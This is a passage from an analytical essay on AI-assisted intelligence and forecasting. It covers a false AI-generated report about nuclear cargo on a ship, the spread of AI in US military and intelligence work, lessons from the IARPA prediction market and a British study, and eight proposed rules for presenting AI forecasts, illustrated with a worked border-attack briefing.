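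The second use of AI could also have changed the content. Belem and colleagues found that models often strengthen hedged claims when they rewrite them. If the chatbot first wrote that the cargo "could be" nuclear components, the formatting step may have removed the doubt. The public accounts don't include either version, so an investigator would need the log of the analyst's conversation to check.

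### A check that came late

The human check prevented a boarding, but it came after the report had circulated and aircraft had taken off. By then, a pilot's mistake or a nervous crew could have caused a clash. The analyst could have checked the claim at the start without that risk, but apparently didn't notice the error, much like the doctors who followed mistakes planted in ChatGPT's output.

CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. If so, the safety of the system depends on how reliably the last check works. Suppose it catches 90% of the false reports that get that far. The chance that at least one of ten gets through is

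1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Nobody has explained why officials re-examined the intelligence. If they always do so before a boarding, they will probably do it next time, but they may not if this check happened because one officer happened to be suspicious.

Cancelling the operation also didn't remove the report from the computers of everyone who had received it. An AI system that searches old reports could reuse it within seconds, much as analysts kept using a fabricator's claims about Iraq. For example, the system might raise its forecast of an Iranian nuclear test within a year from 2% to 15% after finding the ship report. The error will persist after the incident unless someone withdraws the report from every database and reruns the forecasts that used it.

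### How far the agencies have adopted AI

US intelligence agencies were using generative AI before ChatGPT existed. Fortune (2024) describes a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, in which the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases. The Defense Intelligence Agency's then head of AI said the work would have been impossible without AI. By the spring of 2026 the CIA had announced its first AI-generated report.

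The military has moved even faster. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to make it an "AI-first" force and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". According to Schuler, the strategy covers everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. All three million of the department's civilian and military staff are to get leading AI models, including on classified networks, according to a memo quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

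The war with Iran began the next month. Software helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Military Times. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that US forces used Anthropic's tools in the attack within hours of President Trump declaring that the government would stop using them. This suggests the military already found the tools hard to do without.

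Rules for checking AI output have not kept up with its use. Under the Pentagon's principles, military AI should be traceable and reliable, and people should use appropriate judgment. But CNN found that organisations use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. The senators complained that the administration had also revoked National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security.

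### The case for speed

Officials argue that AI helps commanders choose targets and move forces faster, and that the United States must not fall behind if it may one day have to fight China. America's opponents are also using AI. In September Anthropic said it had stopped someone linked to Iran from using its Claude models to track US naval forces.

Slow human work can also kill people. In late February, a US missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators found two main failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information. Software that reads every note could prevent such an error. However, the senators cite reports that an AI targeting system relied on outdated map data in the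 same strike, and a faster system will still produce wrong answers if its data is outdated.

Two days before CNN's story, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). With 1,000 targets in a day, ten people working around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each. That might be enough to confirm a target that analysts had studied for years, but probably not to investigate a new one. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, similarly said of the ship case that AI's advantages create risks when speed comes before verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). His point is sound, though Chinese state media had an obvious interest in publicising an American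 blunder.

The value of speed depends on the decision. A mobile missile launcher may move within minutes, so a commander may have to act on an unverified report. Analysts have more time to check a report about a cargo ship, and AI can give them even more. If a chatbot reduces a six-hour task to one hour, the analyst can spend two hours checking the result and still finish three hours early. The analyst who wrote the ship report may well have saved that much time, but evidently didn't spend enough of it checking the manifest.

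### Why one incident gives no failure rate

Nobody outside the government knows how many AI-assisted reports the military produced that spring. One dangerous error in 50 reports would be alarming, while one in 100,000 might be better than the rate for human analysts. Even a very low rate could produce frequent incidents at the scale Hegseth plans. If three million people each asked a chatbot one question a week, and one answer in a million led to a false alarm this serious, there would be about three such alarms a week.

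The public record is also a poor sample of successes and failures. Agencies rarely reveal a success, because that could expose a source or a method. They hide failures too, and this one took months to become public. The publicised successes often come from companies with something to sell. Rhombus Power says it predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. If so, that was a good forecast, but it is weak evidence of skill, because 80% is only 1.6 times the probability given by someone who said 50%. The company also chose which forecast to mention.

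The senators want agencies to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency meets that standard for human errors, and one that tried to meet it for AI might stop using AI even where it does better than people. An inspector general could instead draw a random sample of AI-assisted reports and a matching sample written without AI, and have experts check both against the original sources. If 300 AI-assisted reports contained no serious errors, the rate of serious errors would probably be below 1%. A command that issues 10,000 such reports a year could still issue nearly 100 with serious errors, so the inspectors would need a much larger sample before anyone relied on these reports to board a ship.

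## Getting forecasts used well: interviews and proposed rules

In the ship case, commanders acted on an AI system's answer before anyone checked it. US agencies had the opposite problem with an earlier forecasting tool, which was fairly accurate but rarely influenced their reports.

### An accurate market that few analysts used

In 2010 IARPA (the US intelligence agencies' research arm) and an office under the director of national intelligence set up the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. Officials bet points instead of money on future events.

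About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the market. Stastny and Lehner found it more accurate than intelligence reports, though part of the difference may be due to the reports' vague wording. Yet by one insider's estimate, only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market. The NIC ran it for a time and then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders believed running a permanent service was not their job. The funding ran out in 2020.

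To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 people who knew the market or the tournaments that produced the Good Judgment Project (*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, 2022). The interviewees ranged from regional analysts to a national security adviser. The table shows how many mentioned each of five possible obstacles.

| Obstacle | Interviewees |
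|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 14 (56%) |
| Ignorance of how accurate the tools were | 12 (48%) |
| Difficulty of using them | 2 (8%) |
| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) |

Analysts gained nothing from citing the prediction market, and no office was responsible for making them cite it. One interviewee thought mid-level officials would fear a record of their errors. Another said the market disrupted the hierarchy because a junior analyst's forecast counted as much as a senior one's. An analyst who had ignored the market assumed its users were bored colleagues without "an actual job".

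The difference between a 20% and a 40% chance matters whenever a leader's threshold for acting lies between the two, though one interviewee argued that most major decisions don't depend on it. The complaint that forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful" is harder to answer, because an accurate answer has little value if nobody needed to know it.

The interviews support the first three explanations but can't rank them, since only three more people gave the first than the third. The main question asked how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, which was likely to draw answers about budgets and sponsors. The low score for transparency may also be misleading, because officials who never used the market had little reason to complain that they couldn't see how it worked. When the researchers asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most people wanted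 to know how the method worked or who had taken part.

Many interviewees thought one senior official who demanded the forecasts could overcome much of the resistance. AI already has such champions. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). The obstacles that stopped the market may therefore be much weaker for AI, and agencies may adopt it before they know how accurate it is.

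### What British officials wanted from AI

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to present AI-derived intelligence to ministers and senior officials. The study was commissioned by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the country's senior intelligence committee. The researchers spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials received invented AI findings about a threat to an election.

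The 16 officials questioned the AI findings much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They thought its findings could justify an investigation, but that drastic action would require other evidence as well. A few wanted to know how the model had been trained and tested. Others could not follow the technical discussion, and one said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

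The officials knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. No second group received the same claim from a human source, so we can't tell from the exercise how much of the officials' caution was about AI. In the ship case, commanders apparently didn't know that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Officials may be cautious about AI only when someone tells them it was used.

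The study also describes how errors could accumulate when one model uses another's output, and how an early AI warning could still influence officials after analysts had found the risk to be lower. Checking every answer by hand could use up the time that AI saved. But some participants worried more about not using AI, and one warned that analysts might cause an "intelligence failure" if they could not search the growing mass of data.

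Hughes and colleagues recommend formal accreditation for AI systems, training for analysts and officials, and short, optional expert briefings before major decisions. They want the main judgment to be clear to anyone, with technical details available on request. These proposals are sensible, although optional briefings may mostly attract officials who already understand AI.

Their method for conveying uncertainty is less convincing. An analyst would reduce a model's technical record to its accuracy and consistency, combine those into one rating, and use the rating when choosing both the probability word and the statement of analytic confidence. But she can't tell from a single rating which of the two to change. If only 70% of a model's 90% forecasts come true, she should lower the likelihood of a new 90% forecast to 70%. If the model has no record on similar questions, she should instead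 lower her confidence and explain why.

### Labelling AI's contribution

Participants in the British study generally thought a finished report needed to say only that AI had been used. Hughes and colleagues didn't think every use needed a label, and they asked the government's head of intelligence assessment to set a threshold for when one was needed. In the United States, ODNI's analytic standards already require analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. That requirement should cover AI systems, but it doesn't specify how much AI must contribute before readers need to know. CIA analysts have been experimenting with how to check and cite AI's contributions, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*.

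A reasonable test for whether AI use needs a label is whether the main judgment would change if the AI system were wrong. A chatbot's identification of a ship's cargo would need a label under this test, but a spelling check would not. The label should also be specific. The commanders would have learned little from "This report used AI", but they would have known what to do next if they had read "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, and no nuclear engineer has checked it."

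Labels can have unwanted effects. One British participant warned that details about a tool might lead readers to give the tool too much weight and ignore other sources. Agencies could test this cheaply by giving officials copies of the same report with no label, a general label or a specific one, and planting an error in some of the copies.

### Adding forecasts to existing analysis

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), written for the Turing Institute and an American think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. AI systems have since matched professional forecasters on public questions, but those tests include few surprise attacks, so the results don't fully refute the report's conclusion.

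They recommend that analysts treat a model's output as one piece of evidence and compare it with other evidence, instead of sending it to leaders as finished intelligence. They see the most promise in using models to track signs of conflict and work out what might follow a sudden shock. They also propose a programme that begins with better data, adds a set of specialised models and ends with a simulation of world conflict. The figures for staff and start-up costs are very rough because they come from estimates for new US military space organisations. The first stage might cost $10 million to $60 million a year and the second $240 million to $460 million.

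One test they suggest is whether a model could have predicted Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks from what analysts knew beforehand. This test has a serious flaw: any language model's training data covers both attacks, so the model could answer correctly from memory.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, makes a more modest proposal. It recommends that analysts combine forecasting with methods they already use, such as scenario planning and Red Teams. This would probably meet less resistance than the prediction market did. But trials of another existing method, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, found little or no gain in accuracy, so an agency should score forecasts made with and without each technique before requiring analysts to combine them.

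Contributors to the CIA's journal disagree about how fast intelligence agencies should change. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warns that US intelligence could become obsolete without radical reform. Edmondson, in *Judgment Under Tempo*, worries that systems that reward speed and easy reading gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or withhold judgment. He adds that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. An agency could look for this damage by having analysts forecast the same events after one hour with an AI system and after a full day.

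In Martin's account, leaders delegate work to analysts. An analyst who uses an AI system delegates part of that work again. If she can't explain the system's result, the leader is relying on a judgment that neither of them understands.

### Eight rules for AI forecasts

The failures and experiments suggest eight rules for any AI forecast that goes to a leader. Several resemble existing proposals, but no agency seems to have published a test of all eight together.

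1. Ask a question that someone can later score. It should define the event and give an end date, unlike the warning of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. The date also helps readers interpret changes. If an attack has a 22% chance within 14 days and the daily risk is constant, the chance for the remaining week falls to about 12% after seven quiet days, although each day is as dangerous as before. The cost is that a precise question may miss what a leader cares about. One of the people interviewed by Samotin and colleagues suggested asking both broad and narrow questions.

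2. Print the number beside the probability word. This would have shown President Kennedy that "a fair chance" meant about 30%. Readers in the NATO experiment understood words better when they also saw numerical ranges, and Perry World House (2022), a University of Pennsylvania research centre, recommends explicit percentages after interviewing national security officials. Some readers will mistake the figure for a measurement, and analysts will be easier to blame.

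3. Keep likelihood apart from confidence. Readers of the 2007 Iran estimate could not tell which one "moderate confidence" meant. The evidence for this rule is mostly a record of such confusion, since experiments have not shown that separate statements lead to better decisions. It costs a busy reader an extra sentence, which should explain what could change the forecast and by how much.

4. Make the sources traceable, including any AI system. Analysts could then see that many reports came from Curveball, or that a cargo's identity came from a chatbot. An agency can protect names by giving each source a code that stays the same in every report. Even codes can help a spy work out who the sources are, so access would have to be limited, and tracing claims takes time.

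5. Record dissent, with a number and a reason. In 2002 the Energy Department's view of Iraq's aluminium tubes deserved more weight than a count of agencies would have given it. Fifteen of the 25 American interviewees would require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a box to tick. Leaders can also seize on whichever dissent suits them. And an objection that a model wrote on request should not count as someone's view, because, as *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* warns, such models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

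6. Give a forecast for each option. A single forecast of whether Iran's government will fall is little use to a president deciding whether to attack. Officials also have to judge how good or bad each outcome would be, a task that CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, assigns to policymakers. The case for this rule is mainly logical. In practice, AI systems have done worse on conditional questions, and nobody can score the forecast for an option that the leader rejects.

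7. Keep a log of every query. Otherwise an official can ask 20 times and report only the answer he wanted. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the explanations analysts considered and their doubts about sources usually stay behind when a report goes out, and it proposes a searchable record of the whole analysis. Such a log would show an enemy exactly what a government feared. Analysts might also avoid awkward questions if their managers could read it, so only auditors should have routine access.

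8. Have someone outside the chain of command score the forecasts. Most agencies don't know how accurate they are. *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science* recommends regular numerical monitoring, and Barbara Mellers, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, argues in a National Academies publication that agencies can't judge new tools without it. Forecasters may respond by choosing easy questions, so the scorer should choose some of them.

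The eighth rule raises the question of who should do the scoring. Ten of the American interviewees wanted ODNI to run future crowd forecasting, and eight wanted the NIC, which is part of ODNI, to run it. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024) also argues for crowd forecasting at ODNI. But ODNI's director serves the president. An auditor who reports to the legislature would be harder to pressure, though the agencies would have to open their secret files to an outsider.

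### A briefing on a border attack

Suppose that on 14 March an AI system puts the chance that a neighbour, Northland, will attack within 14 days at 22%. Analysts' estimates range from 10% to 35%, and the leader's threshold for calling up reserves is 10%. The page could read:

> An attack by Northland before the end of 28 March is unlikely (about 22%) if we take no new military steps. "Attack" means that at least 500 of its soldiers cross the border. Our confidence is low. If we leave out one intercepted order, the forecast falls to 12%, and a satellite pass tomorrow is equally likely to move it to about 40% or about 4%. The 22% is the average of 20 runs of an AI system, using wording we fixed beforehand. Five analysts who had not seen that figure gave 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. The analyst who gave 10% believes this is an annual exercise, while the one who gave 35% thinks Northland has brought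 too much fuel for an exercise. If we quietly disperse our aircraft, the system still gives 22%. If we publicly call up reserves, it gives 30%. The system's record on such questions is too short for us to judge these two figures. Of 150 earlier events that the system gave a 15% to 30% chance, 36 happened (24%). Few were surprise attacks.

Stating the number would matter even more in a British version, because the UK scale has no term for a chance between 20% and 25%. The analysts' average is also 22%, but this agreement is only mildly reassuring because they read the same intercepted order as the system.

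The leader should first ask where the 10% threshold comes from. Suppose a call-up does 1 unit of harm, and an attack does 14 units if the reserves are at home but only 4 if they are in place. The call-up would then prevent 10 units of harm in an attack, so it is worthwhile if the chance of attack is above 10%. No analyst's estimate is below that, so the leader can call up the reserves without settling their disagreement. If the call-up would do 3 units of harm because it would wreck the harvest, the threshold rises to 30%. The leader should then wait if the forecast is 22%, and it matters a great deal whether the most worried analyst is right.

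The 10% threshold applies only if a call-up doesn't change the chance of attack, so the next step is to ask how each option would affect that chance. The table adds the option of quietly dispersing aircraft, which costs 0.3 units and reduces the harm from an attack to 8.

| Option | Cost | Harm if attacked | Chance of attack | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new steps | 0 | 14 | 22% | 3.08 |
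| Disperse aircraft | 0.3 | 8 | 22% | 2.06 |
| Call up reserves | 1 | 4 | 30% | 2.20 |

Dispersing the aircraft is slightly better than a call-up, even though every forecast is well above 10%. If a call-up left the chance of attack at 22%, its total would fall to 1.88 and it would be the best choice. It would stop being the best choice if it raised the chance above about 26%. The decision therefore depends on how Northland would react to a call-up. The AI system's record is weakest on that kind of question, so the leader should ask people who know Northland's government.

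The leader should also ask what they would lose by waiting for the satellite pass. Delaying the dispersal until tomorrow would lower the expected harm only from 2.06 to 2.03, and only if no attack came first, so it makes sense to disperse the aircraft today and decide on the call-up after the pass.

Someone should check whether Northland could have planted the intercepted order. Even at 12%, dispersing the aircraft is better than doing nothing, by 1.26 to 1.68. The leader can also ask for the log to see whether anyone tried other wordings and left out the answers.
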